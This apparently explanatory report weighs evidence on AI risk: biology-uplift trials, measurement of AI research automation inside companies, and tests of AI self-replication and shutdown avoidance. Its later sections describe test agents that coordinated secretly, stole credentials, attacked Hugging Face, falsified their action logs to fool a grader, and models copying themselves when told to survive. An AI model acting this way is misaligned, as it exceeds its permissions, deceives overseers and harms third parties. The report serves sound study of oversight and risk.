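Part of the problem is that these trials are slow. One of the Active Site trial's authors writes in an essay for METR (2026) that the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. Four leading models came out while it was running. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so the author proposes large trials about every six months to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. That could work if a company can still tighten a model's safeguards after a bad result, but it would not help with a model that people have already downloaded.

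The participants also differed from attackers. They could not ask other people for help, they worked four hours a day for eight weeks, and many barely explored what the models could do. About 40% of those with AI never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong. A determined attacker might be more persistent and resourceful. But Active Site gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without being caught.

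Some attackers would have relevant training. Hong and colleagues point out that such people can recognize bad advice and ask better questions. AI might therefore help them before it helps beginners, in which case a trial of beginners would give a late warning. Trials with experts are harder to run because there are fewer people to recruit and success at original research is hard to define.

Even a perfectly realistic trial of this size could miss the few people whom AI would make dangerous. Suppose AI would make one novice in a thousand dangerous and do nothing for the others. A group of 77 would have only about a 7% chance of including even one such person. If nobody in the group succeeded, the researchers could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about one in 26. The average effect matters most for most medicines and teaching methods, but rare successes matter here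 because a single capable attacker could cause a pandemic.

Researchers also cannot ethically ask people to make a dangerous pathogen. Active Site used separate substitute tasks so that nobody carried out the whole process. The more closely a trial resembles the real threat, the stronger the case against running it or publishing the details.

### What a frightening result would change

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters how such trials affect their view of the danger. Before the results, the median forecaster gave a 0.3% chance that in 2028 people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion in damage. Afterwards the median was 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 kept them the same and nine raised them. Their estimates also moved closer together, but this may be partly because they had seen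 each other's forecasts as well as the trial results.

The forecasters then imagined a repeat with newer models in which 25% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 5% of those without. Their median estimate of the chance of the outbreak would rise to 0.7%, or to 1.3% if half of the people with AI succeeded. Superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists all thought a higher success rate would mean more danger. The CRUX survey lacked this kind of agreement in advance. But a fivefold increase in the success rate would only about double their estimates, because an attack also requires someone with the motive, the materials and the luck to avoid detection. The survey did not sort people by their views on AI, and an outbreak of this size is far short of the existential catastrophe that skeptics and worriers usually argue about.

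In April 2025, before either the METR or the Active Site trial had results, Cotra put a more extreme case to Narayanan. She asked whether he would support pausing AI development if a trial showed that AI could guide randomly chosen high school students through making smallpox, and even help them get the materials. The pause would last until the models failed the test.

Narayanan hoped that regular testing would reveal the ability as it developed, so that governments could respond step by step. He preferred, with low confidence, screening the materials and checking buyers' identities. He thought a pause would be one of the least effective responses. Cotra then asked what should happen if the very first trial gave this result. Narayanan said he could see "some version of a pause being warranted" if the evidence was compelling and a pause would limit attackers' access to the ability. A pause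 would not limit their access if they could download an open model that was nearly as good.

Cotra saw a problem with the second condition. If the alarming trial came in 2027, people might wish they had restricted open models in 2025, but those models would already be in circulation. Narayanan agreed that keeping the option to restrict them had some value. He doubted that this justified restricting open models so early, and first wanted to know whether attackers are held back by a lack of the kind of advice models give. A laboratory trial can help answer that question. But a pause can't keep an ability from attackers if they can already download a model that provides it, so a trial of only the leading companies' models would not show whether Narayanan's second condition is met.

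## Signs that AI research is being automated inside AI companies

Worriers are less concerned about what the biology trials tested, which is what strangers could do with AI, than about AI companies using it to automate their own research. Toner and colleagues describe two dangers. As AI does more of the research, people understand less of it, so they are more likely to miss that a model is flawed or pursuing its own goals. People also have less time to respond to each new ability. In the worst case, research speeds up enormously in secret, and the public finds out only when the resulting systems begin to act in the world.

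In the conversation that Cotra and Narayanan published in April 2025, Cotra imagined a crystal ball that showed AI rapidly gaining authority over many kinds of work inside AI companies, reaching the level of a team lead, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money. Narayanan, a leading skeptic, said this would be "really strong evidence" and would substantially change his views on much of what they had discussed.

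He already expected companies to hand more and more decisions to AI, but over decades, so the speed would surprise him. He also strongly supported the transparency needed to see this happening, which he considered a much lighter intervention than restricting open models.

### Four models of automation

People at CSET's July 2025 workshop, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, agreed that those companies already used their best models to build better ones. One successful researcher said that on well-chosen tasks, AI could do in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. The participants disagreed about where this would lead, and often misunderstood each other because they pictured the process differently. Toner and colleagues describe four such pictures.

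In the explosion model, AI starts by doing a small share of the research and raises productivity by perhaps 20%. As AI improves, it takes over more of the work, and the gain grows to tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but progress is so fast that AI can soon do them too. The fizzle model begins the same way, and AI may still end up doing much of the work. But each round of improvement yields too little to drive the next one, so capabilities level off fairly early.

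The Amdahl's law model uses the rule that Kapoor and Narayanan applied to the CRUX result. AI takes over some kinds of work, such as coding and running experiments, but not others, such as devising a new research program. Suppose a project takes 100 hours and AI makes 80 of them ten times faster. The project then takes 28 hours, 8 for the AI's part and 20 for the rest, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 hours, so it could go at most five times as fast.

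In the expanding pie model, each time AI takes over a task, researchers find that further progress depends on something else that AI cannot yet do. People therefore remain central to research, even though it may become very fast.

### Telling the models apart

The workshop produced three groups of indicators. The first covers broad abilities, such as completing long tasks, handling "messy" tasks with vague goals, and learning new skills on the job. The second consists of benchmarks for AI research, ordered from engineering to running experiments, proposing ideas and setting strategy. The third comes from inside the companies and includes how they divide their spending, whom they hire, how large the tasks they delegate to AI are, and how far their private models are ahead of their public ones.

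Toner and colleagues mostly leave open how these indicators would differ between the models, but much of it follows from the definitions.

| | Explosion | Fizzle | Amdahl's law | Expanding pie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad abilities | Keep improving, even on messy tasks | Improve, then level off | Stay weak in certain areas | Improve, but fall short on each new kind of task |
| Research benchmarks | AI climbs the whole ladder, faster and faster | AI climbs, then slows down | AI gets stuck on some rungs | AI masters today's rungs, but the ladder needs new ones |
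| Inside companies | People do less and less while progress accelerates | People do less, but progress slows | People spend their time on the same few remaining tasks | People keep moving to new tasks |

Early on, all four models look much the same, with AI doing more of the coding and people getting more done. The explosion and fizzle models stay alike the longest, because AI's share of the work rises in both. They differ in whether progress keeps accelerating. To distinguish Amdahl's law from an expanding pie, an observer would have to know whether researchers spend the hours that AI cannot speed up on familiar tasks or on tasks that didn't exist before. In the example above, there are 20 of those hours, and they go from a fifth of the project to 71% of it.

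Indicators from inside companies can lag, since a company could sideline its researchers well before it changed whom it hired. Scores on the top rungs of the benchmark ladder may also come late, so Toner and colleagues suggest measuring how long AI takes to get from one rung to the next, which might help predict when it will reach the top.

### Measuring oversight as well as speed

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies and outsiders could begin to track. They cover how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is improving, and whether people can still supervise the work. The paper defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could widen the gap if AI produces more than people can review, or if researchers lose their detailed knowledge of the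 code. It could also narrow the gap, since AI systems leave fuller records than people do and can help check each other's work.

The table shows seven of the metrics, with Chan and colleagues' ratings of how feasible each is to collect and how sensitive the information would be.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| AI's scores on research tasks | High | Low |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI helps them | High | Low |
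| How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert the research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| AI's role in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

The metric for high-stakes decisions comes closest to Cotra's crystal ball. Whenever a company scaled up a training run, divided computing power among its teams or decided to release a model, the staff involved would fill out a short survey. They would report whether AI had supplied the options, whether they had adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and how they had supervised it. This is among the information companies would least like to share. Test scores and staff estimates are the easiest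 metrics to collect and publish, but people in this dispute already have reasons to dismiss them.

Most of the metrics are ambiguous on their own. A smaller research staff might mean AI has replaced people or the company has run short of money. Headcount could also rise until shortly before full automation, because people become more valuable while they are the bottleneck. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend combining metrics. It would be a serious warning if AI played a growing part in important decisions while the defects in its work increased.

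Skeptics also have a reason to watch the oversight gap. In a note on Substack, Narayanan calls the human bottleneck in AI research "a good thing" and essential for staying in control. He thinks people can safely leave many tasks to AI as long as they can check it at enough points in the process. A fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could break that balance, and he considers it a more important and practical target for regulation than limits on computing power. A worrier and a skeptic could therefore both see a shrinking human role in oversight as bad news, even if they disagree about whether an intelligence explosion is likely.

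### Can AI choose good experiments?

In July 2025, workshop participants knew of no benchmarks for the upper half of the ladder, where researchers propose ideas and set strategy. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) has since tested part of "research taste", an ability this work requires. Research taste includes choosing interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. TasteVal supplies the problem and tests the other two skills. The model being tested chooses the experiments and draws conclusions from the results, while a separate coding agent, the same one for every model, runs the experiments. Work on a task stops after 40 hours of computing on an H100 chip or 120 hours of elapsed time.

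Sherburn measures research taste by how much experimental computing a researcher needs to reach a given score, so someone who matches an expert's score with half as much computing has twice the expert's taste. The study tested 20 models and 24 human experts on new, open-ended research tasks, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each of the eight tasks. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A model run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's.

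Since December 2025, the efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores on the same tasks have kept doubling every 14.6 months. Both could be true if returns diminish, since an expert might need several times as much computing power to raise a score slightly. A worrier will prefer the efficiency measure because scarce computing power for experiments limits research. A skeptic can answer that the results are not improving any faster than before.

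TasteVal also gives the models a fixed problem and a score to improve. The CRUX agents had to judge for themselves what would make a convincing paper, and failed. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested another kind of judgment by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the estimate for human researchers was 77%. If AI is better at improving a score than at judging safety research, automation could speed up capabilities more than safety. Chan and colleagues want companies to track whether it does.

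### The estimate from inside Anthropic

The outside estimate behind the AI Futures Project's November forecasts came from METR and concerned Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes how METR made it. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company between August 12 and October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use.

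The central measurement is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

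*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR says the drop could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that someone who looked only at public models, and not at those Anthropic has kept private, could see a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise no change in pace.

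AI's share of the acceleration is harder to estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power does not explain the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check that reasoning because Anthropic redacted it.

Lifland and colleagues estimated from these numbers that AI had produced a 1.7-fold speedup. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase over the old rate gives about the same figure (1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72). This surprised even the worriers. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's model, the group's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had taken part in the CSET workshop, had expected a speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, according to Mowshowitz.

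The AI Futures Project then used several methods to estimate when AI would be able to replace the best human researchers. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's record of how much of its research AI handles gave late 2027, and extending the speedups that staff report gave mid-2028. The group's full model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. That date moved later when the group also assumed a speedup of only 1.2 times in May. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that the modeling might contain errors, but they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

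These dates agree fairly well, but they are far from independent, since several of the methods rely on data from Anthropic. A mistake about how quickly the company is progressing could affect most of them. The group had also changed its preferred measure only in August, when *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) replaced time horizons with the speedup that AI gives software engineers. The group had found it unclear which time horizon, if any, would amount to automated coding.

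### What a doubling would mean

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled overall progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument starts from the fact that models improve both because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find more efficient methods. If AI speeds up only the search for methods, that search has to more than double in speed. Suppose better methods normally account for a share s of progress. To double the total, progress in methods must speed up by a factor m such that

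(1 − s) + s × m = 2.

m is 3 if s is one half and 2.5 if s is two-thirds. Cotra estimates that m is 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size and cause of the speedup are uncertain.

Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes for simplicity that the two are equally important, so progress grows with the square root of their product. If computing power stays the same, doubling progress takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so sustaining the faster pace takes still more labor. Cotra therefore estimates that AI now multiplies labor by about ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every calendar day. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about twelve.

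A skeptic could reply that AI may not have caused the doubling, since no randomized trial has found a speedup anywhere near tenfold, although the published trials tested older tools on other people. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that if AI added less labor than Cotra thinks, the same research effort must have produced more progress than people expected. That would also make an explosion more likely, because AI would need to add less labor to keep progress accelerating. On this argument, anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to revise their view of either how much labor AI adds or how much progress a given research effort produces.

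However, a doubling fits all four of the workshop's models. Under Amdahl's law, AI would double the pace of research if it made about 56% of the work ten times faster. Davidson thinks the result rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis too. The models differ more in what they predict next. In Cotra's formula, a hundred times the labor makes progress in methods ten times as fast, with no upper limit, while the limit in the earlier Amdahl example is five times. A second measurement in late 2027 could therefore be more informative than the first. Bottlenecks would look more likely if the pace were still about twice the old rate, and an explosion would look more likely if it had doubled again.

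Before METR published its estimate, Narayanan had responded in a Substack note to some of Anthropic's evidence, a chart showing how much of the company's research AI does at different levels of automation. He objects to jumping from delegating tasks to automating them, then to faster progress, and then to an intelligence explosion. He points out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all of their code but still need engineers, and that it remains unclear how much their users have gained. He also expects AI to make researchers' ideas more alike, which could slow the field even as each person gets more done.

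METR's estimate bears on one of those steps because it concerns the pace of progress, not just the amount of delegation. But it does not show the kind of authority over people and money that Narayanan told Cotra would change his mind. On Anthropic's chart, the highest level, which Narayanan takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%.

Internal data from other companies can support the opposite conclusion. The OpenAI and Google task lengths that Naam compared with benchmark extrapolations fall even further short of the original *AI 2027* scenario, whose tasks are 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. Yet Lifland and colleagues estimate that the speedup at Anthropic is five months ahead of the same scenario. Both comparisons could be right, because a company can speed up its research a great deal by giving AI many short tasks. But unless skeptics and worriers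 agree in advance whether to track task length or the pace of progress, each side can choose the measure that supports its view.

### Who can look, and what they can publish

Most of this information is available only to the companies, which have reasons to shape what others see because rapid acceleration can impress investors and alarm regulators. Toner and colleagues note that companies often have little incentive to collect the information, may regard it as a trade secret, and may release it selectively to attract investors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but this does not show how much the research has improved.

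Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a threshold. In August, the company said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

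An outside review by METR (2026) of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, also found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. METR thought the survey provided little evidence anyway because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. It agreed that the risk was very low, but based that judgment only on other evidence.

The terms of access have changed since then. For its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) tested the model for ten business days through the API that customers use. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to bank examiners who work inside a bank. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow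 redactions.

METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in the assessment of research speed. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose the removals and say whether a conclusion depended on the removed material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it did not want to help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

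OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Its four assessors, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. The agreed scopes will therefore partly determine what the public learns about automated research at OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also proposed legislation in November that includes evaluators inside AI companies.

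Redaction lets both camps keep their views. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. A skeptic can reasonably refuse to change their mind based on evidence that outsiders can't examine, especially when METR itself found much of it open to several interpretations. To get around the secrecy, Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report the most sensitive metrics to governments in confidence, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but they could hide one company pulling far ahead, which is how the takeoff in *AI 2027* begins.

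## Attempts by AI systems to copy themselves and avoid shutdown

Outsiders learn about automated research mostly from what AI companies let them see, but a system that escaped its developer's control might turn up on other people's computers. Of the questions that the skeptics and worriers forecast in 2023, the best convergent crux was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar project would conclude by December 31, 2030 that the most advanced models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown.

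Rosenberg and colleagues counted models as able to replicate if they could make "detailed and executable plans for duplicating themselves" without direct human help. The resources models acquired could be physical or digital. To avoid deactivation, models had to "successfully resist attempts to shut them down" outside a controlled environment. Evaluators could establish this in the real world or in a close simulation, using their own standards of effectiveness. If they disagreed, a panel would decide by majority view.

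The table gives the participants' forecasts on the ten-minute and one-hour versions of the question.

| Median forecast | Worriers, ten minutes | Worriers, one hour | Skeptics, ten minutes | Skeptics, one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a yes by 2030 | 40% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe after a yes | 20% | 25% | 0.25% | 1% |
| Risk of catastrophe after a no | 12% | 22.78% | 0.15% | 0.10% |

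Each figure is a separate median, so no column describes a single person.

If AI systems did not try to copy themselves and avoid shutdown, worriers would be reassured because AI would have improved for years without showing abilities they consider quite likely to appear. Such attempts would alarm skeptics because skeptics tend to distrust long theoretical arguments and give more weight to demonstrations. The attempts would also count against skeptics' expectation that AI will stay safely under human control for a long time.

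A hypothetical person who held the skeptics' one-hour medians and started at 0.1% would have a likelihood ratio of about 10 for a yes, as in the worked example at the start. That person would give evaluators only a 10% chance of reporting a yes by 2030 even if catastrophe was coming, and so would learn almost nothing from a no. Some real participants would learn much less from a yes. Blake and Yael, the median pair, have likelihood ratios of only about 1.1 and 1.5.

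The worriers disagreed about whether a yes would make them more or less worried. Some would become more worried because it would mean dangerous AI was closer than they had thought. Others would be reassured that evaluators had caught the problem by 2030, and a few thought the two effects might cancel out. The worriers did expect skeptics to learn a lot from the answer. If the worriers' odds of a yes were right, the median skeptic would learn about 120 times as much as the skeptics' own odds implied.

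Only one skeptic, whom the study calls James, thought the abilities were unlikely to be dangerous. He pointed out that models might barely have them, that the question did not require any model to have escaped or harmed anyone, and that a yes answer would probably lead people to strengthen safeguards.

### Rented servers or secured clusters

One reader of the study could not tell what "avoid being deactivated" required. It might mean keeping copies with several cloud companies, paid for in different ways, so that the remaining copies could replace any that was shut down. Or it might mean breaking into secured private computing clusters and running across them. The reader thought breaking into clusters would be much harder for the largest models, which need specialized hardware, and would take a team of human engineers.

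Suppose METR reports in 2028 that a model can keep copies running on rented servers until the cloud companies close its accounts. A worrier could count this as a yes, while a skeptic who had imagined a break-in at a secured cluster could count it as a no, or accept the yes and leave their risk estimate at 0.1%. Skeptics would then not make the tenfold update that made the question look useful, even though both sides accepted the test result.

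A better rule would specify who is trying to shut the model down, how hard they try and how long the copies have to last. It would also have to define a copy. An AI model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers its developer sets in training. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so an open model mainly needs access to a suitable computer to copy itself. A closed model such as Claude or GPT normally runs on computers its developer controls, and it would have to copy its weights off those computers before it could run independently.

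### What models can do when told to

In April 2025, the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests the separate skills involved in replication. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 types of task, and on the hardest versions of nine types. Models could rent computing power and copy weights out of weakly protected systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that December, the institute reported that success rates on its replication tests had risen from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

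*SOCK*, a benchmark from September 2025, also found that sustaining replication was harder for models than copying themselves (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025). It graded models separately on whether they could create a working copy and whether replication could persist in different computing environments. Significant obstacles to persistence included models losing track of what they were doing and making poor decisions when several agents had to work together.

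In May 2026, Palisade Research tested whether AI agents could break into another computer on a test network and start a working copy of a model there (*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, 2026). In some runs, the new copy then received the same instructions and moved on to the next computer. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, according to Corsummit, while GPT-5.4 and the open model Qwen 3.6-27B each succeeded in 33%. An older and larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% to 19%. Tokenfeed reports that the success rate rose from 6% to 81% within a year, and that one Qwen agent left working copies on machines in four countries, taking about 50 minutes for each.

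The 81% rate overstates how close Claude is to copying itself. Claude and GPT had no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. The result shows that Claude could break into a computer and set up a model there, but not that it could take its own weights from Anthropic. Qwen did copy itself, at the lower rate. Palisade had made the target computers vulnerable on purpose, and said so in some of the instructions it gave the agents.

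### Attempts that nobody requested

A model that can copy itself on request may never try to do so otherwise. In experiments at Fudan University in Shanghai, researchers gave models the goal of survival without telling them to copy themselves. WIRED's *AI Worms and Viruses Are Coming* (2026) reports that 11 of 32 models copied themselves when they received prompts such as "prevent yourself from being killed". This supports part of the worriers' argument about instrumental convergence, but it doesn't show that models will try to survive when nobody tells them to.

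The most serious known case outside a replication experiment occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit known software flaws. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated through a message board they had improvised inside a shared software store. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they were looking for a way to fool the program that graded them.

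OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents found and used other people's login details, took control of servers at Hugging Face, and later gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Resource acquisition, one part of the 2023 question, had therefore happened on real systems without anyone telling the agents to do it. But OpenAI's account mentions no agent that copied its own weights. The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. The agents were trying to deceive the grader, not to avoid shutdown, though the same methods could hide activity from a human investigator.

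The incident also showed that the 2023 question was worded too narrowly, because it assumed that a model would have to duplicate itself. OpenAI routinely launched new agents during its tests, and many of them found the message board and joined in. When engineers rebuilt the software store after an outage in early July, they unknowingly erased an earlier board, and the agents soon set up another. A group of agents can outlast its members without copying any weights, as long as the company keeps starting new agents and those agents can find what earlier ones left behind.

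People disagree about what caused the attack. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, blames poor engineering and thinks it suits OpenAI to describe its models as having intentions. Joshua Saxe, who co-founded a security company, told Scientific American that the testing was normal and that the models had become powerful enough for a failed test to affect real systems. OpenAI's later experiments give both views some support. The models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell by a factor of more than 100 when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT customers. Ordinary precautions could therefore have made the attack much less likely, but the models showed the tendency without them.

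Companies can also miss unprompted attempts. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of the models' reasoning on these tests, and it estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents from its own security tests after searching about 141,000 transcripts. It later realized it had missed some transcripts, found a fourth incident from January, and extended the search to about 481 million. If a company reports no unprompted attempts, that is little evidence that none occurred unless the company also says how thoroughly it searched.

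### Survival outside the laboratory

No publicly documented case shows an AI system copying itself out of its developer's control and then continuing to run while people tried to remove it. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, says that AI agents have already broken out of their own systems and into others, but that full escape is still hypothetical, though perhaps close. The *International AI Safety Report*, published by a group of experts in February 2026, had judged that current systems lacked the capabilities needed for a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas.

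METR came to a similar conclusion about agents inside AI companies. According to BestHub's *Can AI Go Rogue?*, METR found that by February and March 2026 such agents could have started a small unauthorized operation, but that it would probably have failed once people investigated or tried to shut it down. The agents could use employees' credentials to get computing power, but they could not reliably conceal extensive tampering or keep going after someone noticed them, and METR saw no evidence that they could fund themselves. The Hugging Face attack came several months later and involved newer models. In August, one of its investigators expected leading agents to be able to run a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company within about six months.

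A high score on a replication test does not show that copies would survive, because survival also depends on how fast people remove them. Suppose each copy tries to enter a new computer every 50 minutes, succeeds with probability p, and runs for T minutes before someone deletes it. The average number of new copies it makes is then

R = p × T/50.

The number of copies tends to grow if R is above 1 and to shrink if R is below 1. At Qwen's 33% success rate, a copy would have to last about two and a half hours to replace itself. If better-protected computers cut the success rate to one in a thousand, a copy would have to last about 35 days. Each target would also need hardware that could run the model. Palisade's test measured the success rate (p) on computers that were easy to enter and didn't measure how long a copy lasts (T). *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026)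 compares the danger to that of an introduced animal or plant, whose spread also depends on both its abilities and its surroundings.

### Would the question resolve today?

As of early December 2026, the answer is not yet yes. The replication requirement is the easiest to meet, because the rules require only workable plans and Palisade has demonstrated more than that, at least for an open model. It is arguable whether the resource acquisition requirement has been met. The agents in the Hugging Face attack obtained credentials and control of other people's computers, but nobody appears to have shown a model that could cover its own costs for long. The evidence suggests that the deactivation requirement has not been met, since METR thought an unauthorized operation would probably fail once people tried to stop it, and OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible for the attack.

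The rules also require an evaluator to reach the conclusion, so separate incidents alone would not be enough. A panel might have to decide whether Palisade counts as a project similar to METR. The question can't resolve "no" until the end of 2030, and the median skeptic's 1% already looks too low. A worrier might say two of the three parts have nearly been met. A skeptic can reply that the missing part, staying in operation despite efforts to stop it, is what would make the other two dangerous.

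### Why a yes might not move a skeptic

Narayanan rejected the premise of this indicator in his conversation with Cotra. When she listed survival in the wild and avoiding shutdown among the abilities that worried her, he answered that people should assume every model will be able to escape and reproduce, and that safety "shouldn't rely on that being difficult." When they discussed whether he meant this as a prediction, he called it partly a conservative assumption and partly a consequence of his preference for defenses that grow stronger with use.

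He reasons that a safeguard meant to keep models from ever escaping may work for years and then fail all at once. If the first model to escape is extremely capable, nobody will have practiced dealing with one. If weak models spread earlier, defenders can learn from them and build up what he calls an "immune system". A skeptic who already plans for escape has little reason to change their estimate of catastrophe when METR confirms that escape is possible, so for them the likelihood ratio is close to 1. A small outbreak that defenders contained might even reassure them.

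*What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) reports a warning from Anthropic that self-replicating AI is coming soon. The article considers the threat less novel than it seems, because computer worms have copied themselves across networks since the 1980s and people have learned to contain them.

Cotra replied that Narayanan was assuming defenders would keep the advantage as long as they practiced on gradually stronger systems and used AI to help. She was unsure, because powerful AI systems that shared a flaw in their goals might coordinate to undermine human control, and people could not then rely on some AI systems to keep others in check. She also thought he was assuming that if he was wrong, there would be a clear warning in time. Narayanan agreed that he was assuming both. He said that if no warning came, the most likely reason would be that people had not measured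 the right things.

The Hugging Face attack gave both of them some evidence. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate divided up the work, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The group included copies of more than one model. This is the kind of coordination Cotra had in mind, although the agents were trying to pass a test, not take control from people. Other agents saw what was happening and refused to join, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. But those that objected did not stop the attack, and none of OpenAI's examples shows an agent reporting it to a human.

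Narayanan also said he would be more willing to accept that some level of AI capability was too dangerous to build if attackers gained an advantage over defenders as AI improved. He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the US defense research agency DARPA ran for two years until 2016 and, as far as he knew, never repeated. Such contests would test his assumption more directly than another demonstration that a model can copy itself.

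### Attempts or survival as the indicator

Whether AI systems can replicate themselves has become a somewhat less useful crux since 2023, because tests have already shown much of that ability. Skeptics would find it harder to have accounted in advance for an unprompted attempt, since Narayanan's assumption covers only what models can do, not what they will try to do.

One question in the 2023 study was whether, by 2030, a model that had cost at least $10 million would seek power, for example by hacking, spreading itself or getting around its developer's restrictions, and developers would then try to disable or destroy it. The median worrier gave this a 30% chance and the median skeptic 5%. The median worrier's estimate of the chance of catastrophe would have been 30% after a yes and about 18% after a no, and the median skeptic's would have been 0.20% and about 0.12%. OpenAI's response to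 the Hugging Face attack may already qualify as a yes, depending on whether quarantining a model's weights counts as disabling it.

Based on the ten-minute forecasts, the question about attempts would have reduced the median pair's disagreement by about 2%, compared with almost 6% for the question about ability. So the participants did not expect attempts to be the better indicator. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the question about attempts also depended on how the developer reacted, and the answer would have been no if the company had done nothing.

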